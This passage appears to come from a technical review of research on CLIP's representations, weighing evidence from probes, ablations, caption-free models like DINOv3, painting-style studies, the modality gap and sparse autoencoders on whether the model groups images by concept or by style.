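The main confound is that a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Zero-shot classification uses the text vectors as its linear readout, and these may point in different directions from the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues add that a variable can be easy to read from the features even if it explains very little of their variance. They suggest predicting the features from the variable, instead of the reverse, and measuring the share of variance explained. If class explained only 5% of the variance, this would undermine the claim that the high layers organise images by ideas, however accurate the probe, but not the claim that those layers contain shared class features.

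A low probe score can also mislead. Photographs have backgrounds, so a probe may learn to recognise ships from the sea around them, which most sketches leave out. Kutluozen and colleagues avoid this with computer-generated scenes that have the same layout in two visual styles. A probe may also rely on the features that work best for photographs and give little weight to others that work for both styles. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, warn of this problem in brain scans, where choosing the measurements that best separate things people see can exclude those that also respond to touch. They recommend reporting the test in both directions, which here means training on photographs and testing on sketches, then the reverse, since the results can differ.

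Kaplan and colleagues also describe the pattern that separate detectors would produce. Using activity from one brain region, one classifier could tell apart rock, paper and scissors gestures when people made them, and another could do so when people watched them, but neither worked on the other's data. The region may contain two intermingled groups of neurons, one for making the gestures and one for watching them.

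Even a perfect score on the probe test would not show that CLIP can handle a new style, because CLIP probably saw sketches during training, even though the probe did not. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their monkeys, which had experienced every condition many times. The probe test can therefore provide evidence against separate detectors, but researchers can find out whether CLIP needed sketches to form the shared features only by controlling its training data.

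### Switching features off

Researchers can test whether a model uses its shared features by disabling them and measuring how far accuracy falls. They would identify features that matter for dogs in both photographs and sketches, and others that matter only for dog sketches, then switch off equal numbers of each in separate tests. Suppose the model normally labels 60 per cent of dog sketches correctly. If accuracy fell to 20 per cent without the shared features and to 55 per cent without the sketch-specific ones, the model would depend mainly on shared features to recognise dog sketches. The reverse pattern would favour separate detectors for sketches and photographs. Repeating the test on photographs would show whether the loss is specific to sketches, and disabling randomly chosen features would show whether it is specific to the features identified.

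The main confound is that features that respond in many styles may also be more active, so removing them would disturb the network more, whatever they represent. Researchers should therefore match the two sets of features by activation as well as by number. They should also choose the features using one set of images and measure accuracy on another, because otherwise the choice of features will partly produce the result.

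Estimating the effect of one neuron at a time, as Kempf and colleagues did, can miss important neurons. If two neurons can stand in for each other, each may look unimportant alone, although the model fails when both are removed. Switching off whole groups avoids this problem, but setting many activations to zero can put the network in a state that no real picture produces. Replacing them with their average values disturbs the network less.

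## Whether learning from paired text makes the difference

OpenAI's researchers attributed CLIP's abstract features to captions. Since 2021, other researchers have compared models trained with and without captions, and most found that captions add little to robustness when the training images are the same. However, few tested sketches. Captions seem to change how a model groups images, and text descriptions still help when the model assigns a label.

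### Early comparisons

Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *Does language help generalization in vision models?*, compared image networks that all used the ResNet-50 design. Four had learned with the help of text: CLIP, one trained on captioned video, and two trained to write captions or fill in missing words for about 120,000 photographs. The rest had learned from class labels. They included an ordinary ImageNet classifier and BiT-M, which was trained on 14 million labelled images.

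The researchers tested the networks on six image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and birds. They classified images using one, five or ten examples per class, clustered images without labels, and fitted linear probes. The networks trained with text did no better on average than the others, and BiT-M did best.

Devillers and colleagues also measured the distances between ImageNet classes in each network's features. CLIP's pattern of distances differed from the patterns in label-trained networks and in language models, and did not lie between the two. Learning from text apparently reorganised the image features without making them more useful on these tests.

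But the networks' training images differed greatly, from 120,000 photographs to CLIP's 400 million web pictures, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of text. It also included no drawings of objects.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* describes a cleaner test. The researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs to create ImageNet-Captions, which Kempf and colleagues later used. The text contains the class name for 94 per cent of the photographs. The researchers trained a CLIP model on the photographs and their text, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the photographs and their class labels. They also trained classifiers on smaller samples, and a CLIP model whose only captions were phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

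| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr text | 31.5 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| CLIP, class name in a set phrase | 50.5 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| Classifier, all photographs | 48.7 | 21.6 | 10.8 |
| Classifier, 40 per cent of them | 33.8 | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| Classifier, 30 per cent of them | 29.3 | 10.8 | 3.6 |

On ImageNet, the CLIP model trained on Flickr text scores between the two classifiers trained on less data. On sketches it scores below both, so training on captions gave it no effective robustness. A better text encoder didn't provide any either. With the text encoder from OpenAI's finished CLIP model, kept fixed during training, accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent on ImageNet and 5.0 per cent on sketches, but a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 6 per cent on sketches.

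These results show that a model does not learn to recognise sketches from captions when nearly all its training images are photographs. OpenAI's explanation is that captions help by attaching the same words to pictures that look different. The results are a weaker test of that explanation, because ImageNet has very few drawings for captions to connect with photographs.

The same researchers ran another experiment with 15 million captioned Flickr images, a collection on which CLIP does acquire effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, which matches two altered copies of each picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 for CLIP. Its effective robustness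 was similar to CLIP's. Captions still supplied the class names, but for only 11 per cent of the images, and the network used no other words from them.

The researchers concluded that language helps indirectly, because captions let a model learn from varied web images that nobody has labelled. The later LAION experiments are consistent with this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model only on photos with ordinary web captions, and it was about as weak on renditions as ImageNet classifiers.

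### When captions say more than a label

Some captions are more useful than others. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR using the same photographs, image encoder and alterations to the pictures. They began with about 120,000 photographs from COCO. Paid annotators had written five captions for each picture, following instructions to describe only the important parts and avoid proper names.

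The researchers then fitted linear probes on 12 other datasets. SimCLR averaged 56.0 per cent and CLIP 57.5. When CLIP trained on captions picked at random from each picture's five, instead of always the same one, its average rose to 61.3 per cent.

Trained on 100,000 Flickr images with their original titles, however, CLIP averaged only 34.7 per cent and SimCLR 55.5. People who post photographs seldom describe what is visible in them. Replacing the titles with machine-written descriptions raised CLIP's average to 54.8 per cent, and using five descriptions per image raised it to 58.8. With the original titles, CLIP did worse than SimCLR until the training set reached roughly 500,000 images.

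Inconsistent wording also made captions less useful. In a test with artificial captions for COCO, CLIP averaged 59.2 per cent when the captions listed every labelled object and always used the same word for each, and 56.6 per cent when they left out some objects and switched between synonyms.

Santurkar and colleagues found that SimCLR could not match CLIP by training on more images, and inferred that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. That inference depends on SimCLR and similar methods of the time, and newer image-only models have done much better. The study's 12 datasets also included no collection of sketches.

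*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) presents this study as a seeming counterpoint to the ImageNet-Captions result. Both can be right because they measured different things. Captions can make features more useful for new tasks without reducing the drop in accuracy between photographs and sketches.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that rich captions should also reduce that drop. They give the example of cows that nearly always stand on grass in the training pictures. Because grass varies less in appearance than cows do, a classifier trained on labels learns to rely on the grass. CLIP also has to match each cow to its own caption among captions of other cows. If the captions describe the individual animals, this matching encourages CLIP to learn features of the cow.

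Their mathematical model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a core feature $z_c$ (the cow) and a misleading feature $z_m$ (the grass). In training, the misleading feature agrees with the class with probability $p$. For linear encoders and a simplified loss, the score for class $y$ is approximately

$$y\,\big[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_c+(2p-1)\,z_m\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the core feature within a class. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $p$ is close to 1, and a cow stands on sand, so that $z_m$ is about −1. The score for "cow" is then about $2z_c-1$. The core feature is spread around 1, so this is positive 69 per cent of the time. If the captions contain only class names, the $\sigma^2$ term disappears, the score becomes $z_c-1$, and accuracy on such pictures falls to 50 per cent. A classifier trained on labels gets at most a third of them right.

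Captions can also help by mentioning things outside the main subject. If all the pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. A picture of a wolf beside a bare tree can correct this, but only if its caption mentions the tree. Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy in their model jumps from at most 50 per cent to 100 per cent once captions mention such secondary things often enough. In an example with invented figures (202 classes, a misleading feature twice as strong as the true one, and secondary features at half strength), the threshold is reached when captions mention the secondary things 44 per cent of the time.

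Captions could therefore have a specific advantage over labels for recognising sketches. A drawing of a wolf beside a tree, with both named in the caption, would also teach the model what a drawn tree looks like. The cow argument also implies that good captions could help even without drawings, by making the model rely less on photographic texture. The photo-only LAION model shows little sign of this, although web captions may be too poor to produce the effect. Photographic texture also varies far more than the grass in the example, so the theory's assumptions may not hold for texture.

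Xue and colleagues tested their predictions with small networks trained on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. For a given accuracy on unaltered images, networks trained with CLIP's loss did better than classifiers on six altered versions of ImageNet, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced this advantage. But the CLIP networks were less accurate on unaltered images, so the two kinds of network got about the same share of altered images right. Because the encoders were pretrained, it is also hard to tell how much of the robustness came from the captions.

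### CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained complete image encoders from scratch. They compared CLIP with DINO, a method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. Both models used the ViT-B/16 design and trained for 20 passes on the same 10 million web images, but only CLIP was also given their captions.

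Linear probes on ImageNet scored 65.8 per cent with CLIP's features and 66.4 with DINO's. The two were also close on ImageNetV2, at 53.0 and 53.5 per cent. Captions helped most with fine distinctions. CLIP scored 74.7 per cent to DINO's 54.1 on makes and models of car, and 52.3 to 43.0 on species of bird. DINO was slightly ahead on flowers. Liu and colleagues concluded that data determines robustness, but they tested robustness only on ImageNetV2 and a similar set of new photographs for a smaller benchmark, not on sketches or other renditions.

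The models differed more in which images they represented as similar. The researchers looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. In the examples they show, the pairs that were similar only in CLIP share an object or a piece of writing, even where the style differs, while those similar only in DINO share colours or a visual style.

OpenAI's explanation predicts this result, and the training images cannot account for it, because both models were trained on the same images. But the researchers chose pairs on which the models' disagreement was extreme, so the examples do not show how often CLIP groups pictures across styles.

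Liu and colleagues also ran a small quantitative check, measuring the average similarity between pictures of different letters and digits, and between pictures of different patterns, such as grids and dots. A lower average means the model separates the pictures better.

| Pictures compared | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Different letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 |
| Different visual patterns | 0.497 | 0.478 |

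The figures for letters suggest that CLIP has learned to tell written characters apart, which is useful for matching captions to images that contain text. A chatbot built on the CLIP encoder also scored higher on questions about text in pictures than one built on the DINO encoder, at 47.5 per cent against 40.0. The difference for patterns is only 0.019, too small to support a claim about style. Neither the letter measurement nor the pattern measurement compares a photograph of an object with a drawing of it, so the check does not confirm that CLIP groups objects across styles.

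The nearly equal probe scores show that a model can label photographs without grouping pictures by subject, even if captions do make CLIP group them that way. The same may be true of sketches, since a label can carry over from photographs to sketches even when the two lie far apart in the embedding space, as in the worked example with three numbers.

### Image-only models on sketches

The missing sketch results come from much larger image-only models. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters without captions. They froze it and several other models, fitted a linear classifier to each model's features using ImageNet's labelled photographs, and tested the classifiers on renditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. EVA-CLIP is a very large image-text model, and Web-DINO and Franca are image-only models from other research groups.

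| Model | Trained with text | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | yes | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | yes | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| DINOv3 | no | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 |
| DINOv2 | no | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Web-DINO | no | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 |
| Franca | no | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 |

DINOv3 comes within about a point of the best image-text models on both sets of renditions. Its accuracy drops by 17.1 points from photographs to sketches, compared with 17.3 for SigLIP 2 and 17.4 for Perception Encoder. The classifiers learned their labels from photographs, so the comparison also tests whether class directions carry over from one style to another. They carry over as well in DINOv3 as in the image-text models, so a model can develop class features common to photographs and sketches without learning from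 captions.

This is strong evidence against the view that captions are necessary for such features. It does not show that captions are useless, because the models differ in size, training method and data. DINOv3's training images came mainly from a pool of about 17 billion pictures posted publicly on Instagram. The researchers sorted the pool into clusters and sampled evenly across them, which may have increased the share of drawings and other less common kinds of picture, but they did not count renditions. The model also trained on ImageNet's photographs, without their labels, and a tenth of its training steps used only these.

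The scores in the table come from classifiers fitted to photographs, not from zero-shot classification. When Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 classify zero-shot, using text descriptions, they score about five points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and about four points lower on ImageNet photographs. The test settings may have differed, but CLIP showed the same pattern in 2021, probably because a classifier fitted to photographs relies partly on cues that drawings lack. Zero-shot classification still depends on text, so DINOv3, which has no text encoder by itself, cannot do it without further training.

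Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, matched the data as well as the scale by training Web-DINO and CLIP on the same 2 billion web images. They trained Web-DINO without captions, using DINOv2's method, and built models of each kind with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then attached each frozen image encoder to a language model and tested it with 16 sets of questions about pictures.

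CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving and had the higher average from 5 billion upwards. After training on 8 billion images, counting repeats, the largest Web-DINO also matched CLIP on questions about charts and written text, where captions had seemed most important. Web-DINO models trained on ImageNet alone did worse and did not improve with size. This again suggests that varied data matters, although the web dataset was also far larger than ImageNet.

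Fan and colleagues' main tests were not about sketches. The Web-DINO figures in the table come from Siméoni and colleagues, who did not test the CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on the same images. There is therefore still no comparison on sketches between large models trained with and without captions on the same web images, which would be the most informative comparison for this question.

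### Guidance from a language model

Text could also help without captions for individual pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* compares two ways of using a frozen language model to train an image classifier. Both made classifiers rely more on shape and improved their accuracy on renditions.

Explicit guidance uses a written description of each class. The language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the classifier learns by minimising

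$$L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for class labels. $S_v$ is a table of the cosine similarities between the features of the $N$ images in a batch, $S_l$ is the same table for the descriptions of their classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. If the descriptions of a wolf and a dog are similar, the loss is lower when pictures of wolves and dogs have similar features. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a frozen part of the language model before they reach the classifier, with no extra loss.

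The researchers trained small networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNet-R. Accuracy rose from 10.6 per cent without guidance to 12.1 with implicit guidance and 15.0 with explicit guidance. Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet itself, from 58.7 to 65.6 per cent, so some of the gain on renditions is to be expected from a better classifier. All the ImageNet-R scores are far below those of models trained on web images.

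A separate experiment showed that the extra loss helped mainly through the meaning of the text. The networks learned six DomainNet styles one after another and were scored on both what they learned and how much they forgot. They scored 24.2 per cent without guidance, 24.8 with descriptions assigned to the wrong classes, 26.3 with class names only and 27.7 with full, correct descriptions.

Explicit guidance from a small language model trained only on text raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 15.0 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent using CLIP's own text encoder. In this setting, at least, the useful information did not depend on matching text to images beforehand.

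Language guidance also made the features of different DomainNet styles more alike. For explicit guidance, this is weak evidence that language leads to abstraction, because the loss directly rewards similar features across styles. All pictures of wolves have the same class description, so the target similarity between any two of them is 1, whatever their styles, and class labels alone could set the same target.

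### One feature for typed pictures, drawing code and prose

Language models show a related kind of abstraction without processing any images. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude models represent pictures written as text. The pictures were either ASCII art, which is made of typed characters, or SVG, a code that lists a drawing's circles, curves and other shapes with their positions and colours. They removed any comments that named the parts of a picture, and used sparse autoencoders to find features in a middle layer.

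One feature responded to the "@" that stood for an eye in an ASCII face, the circle that stood for an eye in SVG code, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. Other features responded similarly to mouths, noses and ears, or to whole animals. An "@", a line of code and the word "eye" look nothing alike as text, so these features must respond to what the text represents.

The eye feature's response depended on context. An "@" alone did not activate it, but an "@" that followed the lines forming the top of a head did. In SVG, a small circle activated the feature only after a larger circle representing the face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the response disappeared. A mouth feature also responded mistakenly to a dog's red collar when the code for the actual mouth was further from the eyes.

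Tarng and colleagues also changed a model's activations while it was drawing. Suppressing a feature linked to the word "smile" turned a smiling SVG face into a frowning one, and had a similar effect on an ASCII face. Strengthening a feature linked to "cat" added ears and whiskers. At least some of these features therefore influence what the model draws. The researchers present the work as preliminary and give selected examples, without measuring how many features behave this way.

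The finding shows that a network can develop one feature for a thing across several text-encoded renditions without CLIP's training method. It comes closer to OpenAI's idea of abstraction than most tests with sketches do, because a description of an eye has no outline in common with a drawing of one. But it cannot show that CLIP's image encoder works the same way. The Claude models received characters in sequence, not pixels, and SVG code specifies that a shape is a circle, which an image encoder has to work out from the picture. The finding also does not show that such features can arise without paired text, since web pages and code files often place drawing code next to words describing what it depicts.

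## Whether high layers group images by meaning or by style

OpenAI describes CLIP's highest layers as a loose collection of ideas. That description could be accurate even if something else explains the sketch results, and researchers can test it separately by checking which images the model places close together. The layers have neurons for art styles as well as for subjects, so it is still an open question whether subject or style accounts for more of the variation in the embeddings, and whether the two interfere with each other.

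### Paintings

Paintings are a useful test because artists have painted the same subjects in many styles. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, used 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. They used a language model to shorten each work's description to 300 characters, and checked whether CLIP rated the right summary as most similar to the image. The best vision transformer did so for 81.4 per cent of the works. The same model chose the right style, from phrases such as "an artwork in Baroque style", for only 45.7 per cent, although there were far fewer options.

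Asperti and colleagues conclude that CLIP puts content ahead of style, as one would expect if captions mostly mention content. But they asked for summaries that also kept the style and period, so their comparison does not cleanly separate the two. Styles also overlap. CLIP often confused Impressionism with Post-Impressionism, and the right style was among its top five guesses for 83.1 per cent of the works. It also assigned paintings from several other styles to "Academic", which may be due more to the text vector for that word than to the images.

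Comparing paintings only with other paintings avoids the words. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) took 320 works from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist, and assigned each work the most common movement among its five nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding. This was correct for 86.9 per cent of the works, so CLIP keeps much information about style. Part of the score came from recognising individual painters. When Ashton removed all other works by the same artist, accuracy fell to 76.6 per cent overall, with a small drop for Impressionism (93.8 to 90.0) and a large one for Surrealism (71.3 to 51.3).

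The movements also differ in what they depict, so neighbours in the same movement may share a subject as well as a style. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) avoids this problem by giving ten versions of an image generator the same prompt, which holds the subject fixed. It plots CLIP's features for the results in two dimensions, and the anime-style images lie reasonably far from the photorealistic ones.

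Style can even outweigh meaning in how CLIP's features group images. For *Visual Motif Identification* (2024), Phillips, Grandes Rodriguez and colleagues collected 10,760 images of 20 visual motifs, such as a handshake, a duel or the Pietà, from films, paintings, comics, sculptures and news photographs. When they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the images' CLIP features into 20 clusters, the clusters did not match the motifs. Some contained black-and-white images, drawings or a particular art style, and others contained pictures of a recognisable person, such as Barack Obama. In *MixAtlas* (2026), which divided CLIP embeddings into ten clusters, annotators named some clusters after subjects, such as landscapes, sports and architecture, and others after the kind of picture, including artistic content, informational graphics and stock photographs from two agencies.

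### How one embedding can give different answers

These results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different measures. As an invented example, suppose a two-dimensional embedding places dog photographs, cat photographs, dog sketches and cat sketches in four tight, equally large groups at the corners of a rectangle. The two classes are 1 unit apart and the two styles are 2 units apart.

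| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide the images into two clusters | Photographs in one, sketches in the other |
| Find a dog sketch's nearest neighbour | Another dog sketch |
| Do the same with all other dog sketches removed | A cat sketch |
| Fit a dog–cat probe to photographs and test it on sketches | All correct |
| Silhouette score for class | 0.38 |
| Silhouette score for style | 0.76 |

The silhouette score measures how well a set of labels matches the clusters. For each image it is

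$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to other images with the same label and $b$ the average distance to images with the nearest other label. It runs from −1 to 1. In the example, a researcher who relied on clustering would say that the model groups images by style, and one who relied on the probe would say that class is independent of style. Both would be right.

In Ashton's study, the neighbour test succeeded for 86.9 per cent of the paintings, but the average silhouette score for the four movements was only 0.066, and it was negative for Surrealism. A handful of neighbours can share a painting's movement even when that movement is spread through the others. Phillips and colleagues similarly found that features that had clustered by style and celebrity still contained information about the motifs, since a small network trained on them reached an F1 score (which combines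 precision and recall) of 0.91. That network had a hidden layer and trained on images in all the media, so it may have learned different rules for drawings and photographs.

The clusters matter least for labelling sketches, as the earlier example with three numbers showed. Clusters and neighbours do matter for OpenAI's description, because "organise" suggests that ideas account for most of the distances between images. The evidence from paintings and motifs suggests that this is only partly true.

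### Changing the colour or medium of one scene

A more direct method is to change the style of a picture and see how its embedding moves. Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *StyleComposer*, started from five generated scenes, including a lighthouse, a cat by a window and a ship at sea. They made 23 copies of each with shifted colours, and 12 in other media, such as embroidery, origami, paper cutout and graffiti. For each copy $I'$ of a scene $I$ they computed the direction in which CLIP's embedding $e$ had moved:

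$$d=\frac{e(I')-e(I)}{\lVert e(I')-e(I)\rVert}$$

Lee and colleagues then averaged these directions within each scene, separately for colour and medium, and compared the averages across scenes. If the changes shifted every scene's embedding in the same direction, the cosine similarity between scenes would be 1. It was 0.37 for changes of medium (ranging from 0.20 to 0.58 over the ten pairs of scenes) and 0.24 for changes of colour. They conclude that the embedding mixes a scene's content with its appearance, so the same edit affects different scenes differently.

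The colour figure is hard to interpret because the edits went all the way round the colour circle and the scenes started with different palettes, so there is little reason to expect a common direction. The figure for medium is more relevant to sketches, and it is well above chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions is typically within 0.05 of zero. CLIP's embeddings seem to move in a partly shared direction when a photograph becomes a rendition, but much of the movement depends on the scene. The test used only five scenes, and the image generator may also have altered the objects when it changed the medium.

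*SCFlow* (2025) likewise describes style and content as entangled in CLIP, whose clusters overlap more than those of a model trained to separate the two. This counts against a simple version of the style-separable reading, in which style occupies a few directions of its own. It doesn't show that labelling should fail, because embroidery may shift the embedding of a cat differently from that of a ship without shifting either towards the text for a wrong class. Lee and colleagues did not measure movement towards class descriptions.

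### How close embeddings come to sums of parts

According to a theorem by Uselis and colleagues, a model can handle new combinations reliably only if its embeddings are sums of perpendicular parts. They also measured how closely current models meet this condition.

In the earlier example, a linear classifier learned from photographs of dogs and cats and sketches of cats. Gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. If every permitted training set must also give the same probabilities, all the training examples must lie exactly on the margin. The cat photograph and the cat sketch therefore get the same dog–cat score, so changing the style does not affect it. Since the classifier's weights point along the step from cat to dog, the step from photograph to sketch must be at right angles to that step. The same argument shows that changing a concept produces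 the same shift whatever the other concepts are.

Linear classifiers for $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the number of dimensions is not the obstacle.

The researchers tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on collections of images that vary several concepts systematically. One collection, dSprites, consists of simple shapes that differ in shape, size, colour, orientation and position. To find the part of the embedding that belongs to, say, "square", they averaged the embeddings of all images of squares, after subtracting the overall average. They then added up the parts for each image and compared the sum with its actual embedding:

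$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\lVert f(x)-\sum_i u_{i,c_i}\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert f(x)-\bar f\rVert^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, $\bar f$ is the average embedding, and $u_{i,c_i}$ is the part for the value that concept $i$ takes in that image. A score of 1 means the embeddings are exact sums. Before computing the score, the researchers kept only the directions that linear probes for these concepts use, and rescaled them so that a few dominant directions could not inflate it.

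| | Trained models | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the sum of parts | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Average cosine between steps of different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

The trained models scored above the baseline on every collection, but sums of parts left roughly half the variation unexplained, even in the directions where they fit best. The models come closer to meeting the requirement of right angles. Average cosines of 0.1 and 0.32 correspond to angles of about 84 and 71 degrees. Steps belonging to the same concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, so they were clearly related but far from identical.

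Models with a higher $R^2$ also did better when Uselis and colleagues fitted probes to a tenth of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. The correlation does not prove that the additive structure causes the better performance, but it held for DINO as well as for the image-text models, so the structure does not depend on captions. Uselis and colleagues did not measure the change from photograph to sketch. If it resembles the changes they measured, CLIP's style directions tilt only slightly towards its class directions, and this would mostly affect sketches whose class feature is weak.

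### Separate regions for images and text

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, so a picture of a dog does not lie next to the word "dog". This separation is known as the modality gap. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined the 512 numbers that a ViT-B/32 produces before it scales them to length 1. Using photographs and captions from COCO, they could tell images from texts without error from only two of these numbers. Images and texts each form a thin shell, shaped like a stretched and tilted sphere, whose centre lies well away from zero.

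Similarities between two images are therefore not comparable with similarities between an image and a text. Asperti and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.278 between AI-generated paintings and summaries of the prompts that produced them. *Sparse CLIP* reports a baseline similarity of 0.485 among ImageNet photographs, most of which show different things. The figures come from different pictures, but they illustrate that an image can be closer to an unrelated image than to its own description.

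Zero-shot classification still works because it depends on differences between texts. Let $m$ be the average image embedding, $v$ the departure of one image from that average, and $w_y$ and $w_k$ the text vectors for two classes. The lead of class $y$ over class $k$ is

$$(m+v)\cdot(w_y-w_k)=v\cdot(w_y-w_k)+m\cdot(w_y-w_k)$$

Any component common to all text vectors cancels in $w_y-w_k$. The last term is the same for every image, so it can favour one class over another but cannot distinguish an image of a dog from one of a cat. Only the first term can do that, by comparing the direction from the average image to a given image with the direction from one text to another. Images and texts therefore share a space in the sense that differences between images can be compared with differences between texts.

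Levi and Gilboa suggest that the loss favours off-centre shells. Many captions fit more than one picture in a batch, but training penalises the model for matching a caption to any picture except the one it was paired with. Placing common subjects near the average makes the model less certain about them, which reduces the penalty. When the researchers moved all the image embeddings towards or away from zero and kept the text fixed, the loss was lowest close to where CLIP had put them. This shows that the arrangement works well for the finished model, but not that training produced it for this reason.

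The gap does not separate pictures of written words from other pictures, since both go through the image encoder.

### Splitting embeddings into features

Since some neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers have looked for finer units with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Kempf and colleagues used to compare styles. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from each of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. For every feature they computed a modality score, the share of its activation that comes from images:

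$$\frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images}+\text{average activation on captions}}$$

A feature that responded equally to images and captions would score 0.5. Almost all the features scored close to 0 or 1, meaning that they responded to images alone or to captions alone. This is weaker evidence against the idea of one feature for a thing in every form than it first appears, because an autoencoder also has to reproduce the modality gap, and separate features for the image and caption regions are an efficient way to do so. Many of the image features and text features also pointed nearly at right angles to the gap. The researchers found pairs, each made up of an image feature and a text feature, that became active for the same image and caption and pointed in similar directions.

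How far features split between images and text also depends on the autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that an autoencoder finds more shared features when it chooses them one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), autoencoders trained to align images and text reproduced the embeddings of six encoders almost as well as ordinary autoencoders did. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, they captured 83.7 per cent of the variance, compared with 85.9 per cent for the ordinary ones. If a split set of features and a shared set fit nearly equally well, we cannot tell from the fit which of them the model "really" has.

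Some methods require models to share features. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) fed an autoencoder features from DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. When the active features could differ between sources, 48.8 per cent of the autoencoder's 8,192 features responded to only two of the three. When the researchers required the same features to be active in all three for each image and its caption, no feature responded to only some of the sources. The shared features are useful for comparing models, but they follow from the constraint, so they are not evidence that the models developed common features independently.

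Rare features are also unreliable. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point, and matched up the features from different runs. The average similarity was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation. A feature for dogs would probably appear in every run, but a rare one, such as drawings of stethoscopes, might not, so a single run is poor evidence of whether the model has it.

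### Features that span photographs, logos and written words

*Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into CLIP during training by setting negative outputs to zero and widening the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296. In the sparser of the paper's two large models, about 0.5 per cent of these numbers are active for a typical input. This model is about as accurate as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. It scores 66.1 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch and 90.7 on ImageNet-R, compared with 67.1 and 90.6 for the ordinary CLIP.

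Most of this model's features respond to both images and text, according to the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues, and this was already true after 1 per cent of training. Features could still change what they responded to after that. One first responded to red fruits and assorted animals, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally became a feature for the dog rose, though it still responds to hips.

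The researchers named each feature after the words that activated it most, out of a vocabulary of 98,619, and looked at its top images from a random sample of 80,000. The top images for "dog" and "cat" include realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of the written word. Goh and colleagues saw something similar in the Spider-Man neuron, but here the feature is part of the final embedding, which zero-shot classification uses directly.

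Nobody has counted how many features behave this way. *Sparse CLIP* presents "dog" and "cat" as examples. The modality score can't be used to count them because it only compares images with captions. A feature that responds to the caption "dog" and to photographs of dogs, but not to drawings, could still have a perfectly balanced score.

The study's interpretability measure, clarity, does not show whether high layers group images by meaning or by style either. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the images that activate a feature, averaged again over all active features. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559, compared with 0.521 for the better of two sparse autoencoders and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But the similarities come from OpenAI's CLIP. If CLIP places a logo of a dog far from a photograph of one, a feature that covers both gets a lower score than a feature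 that covers only photographs. Features that match CLIP's existing groups therefore score higher, and the features that would best support abstraction may score lower.

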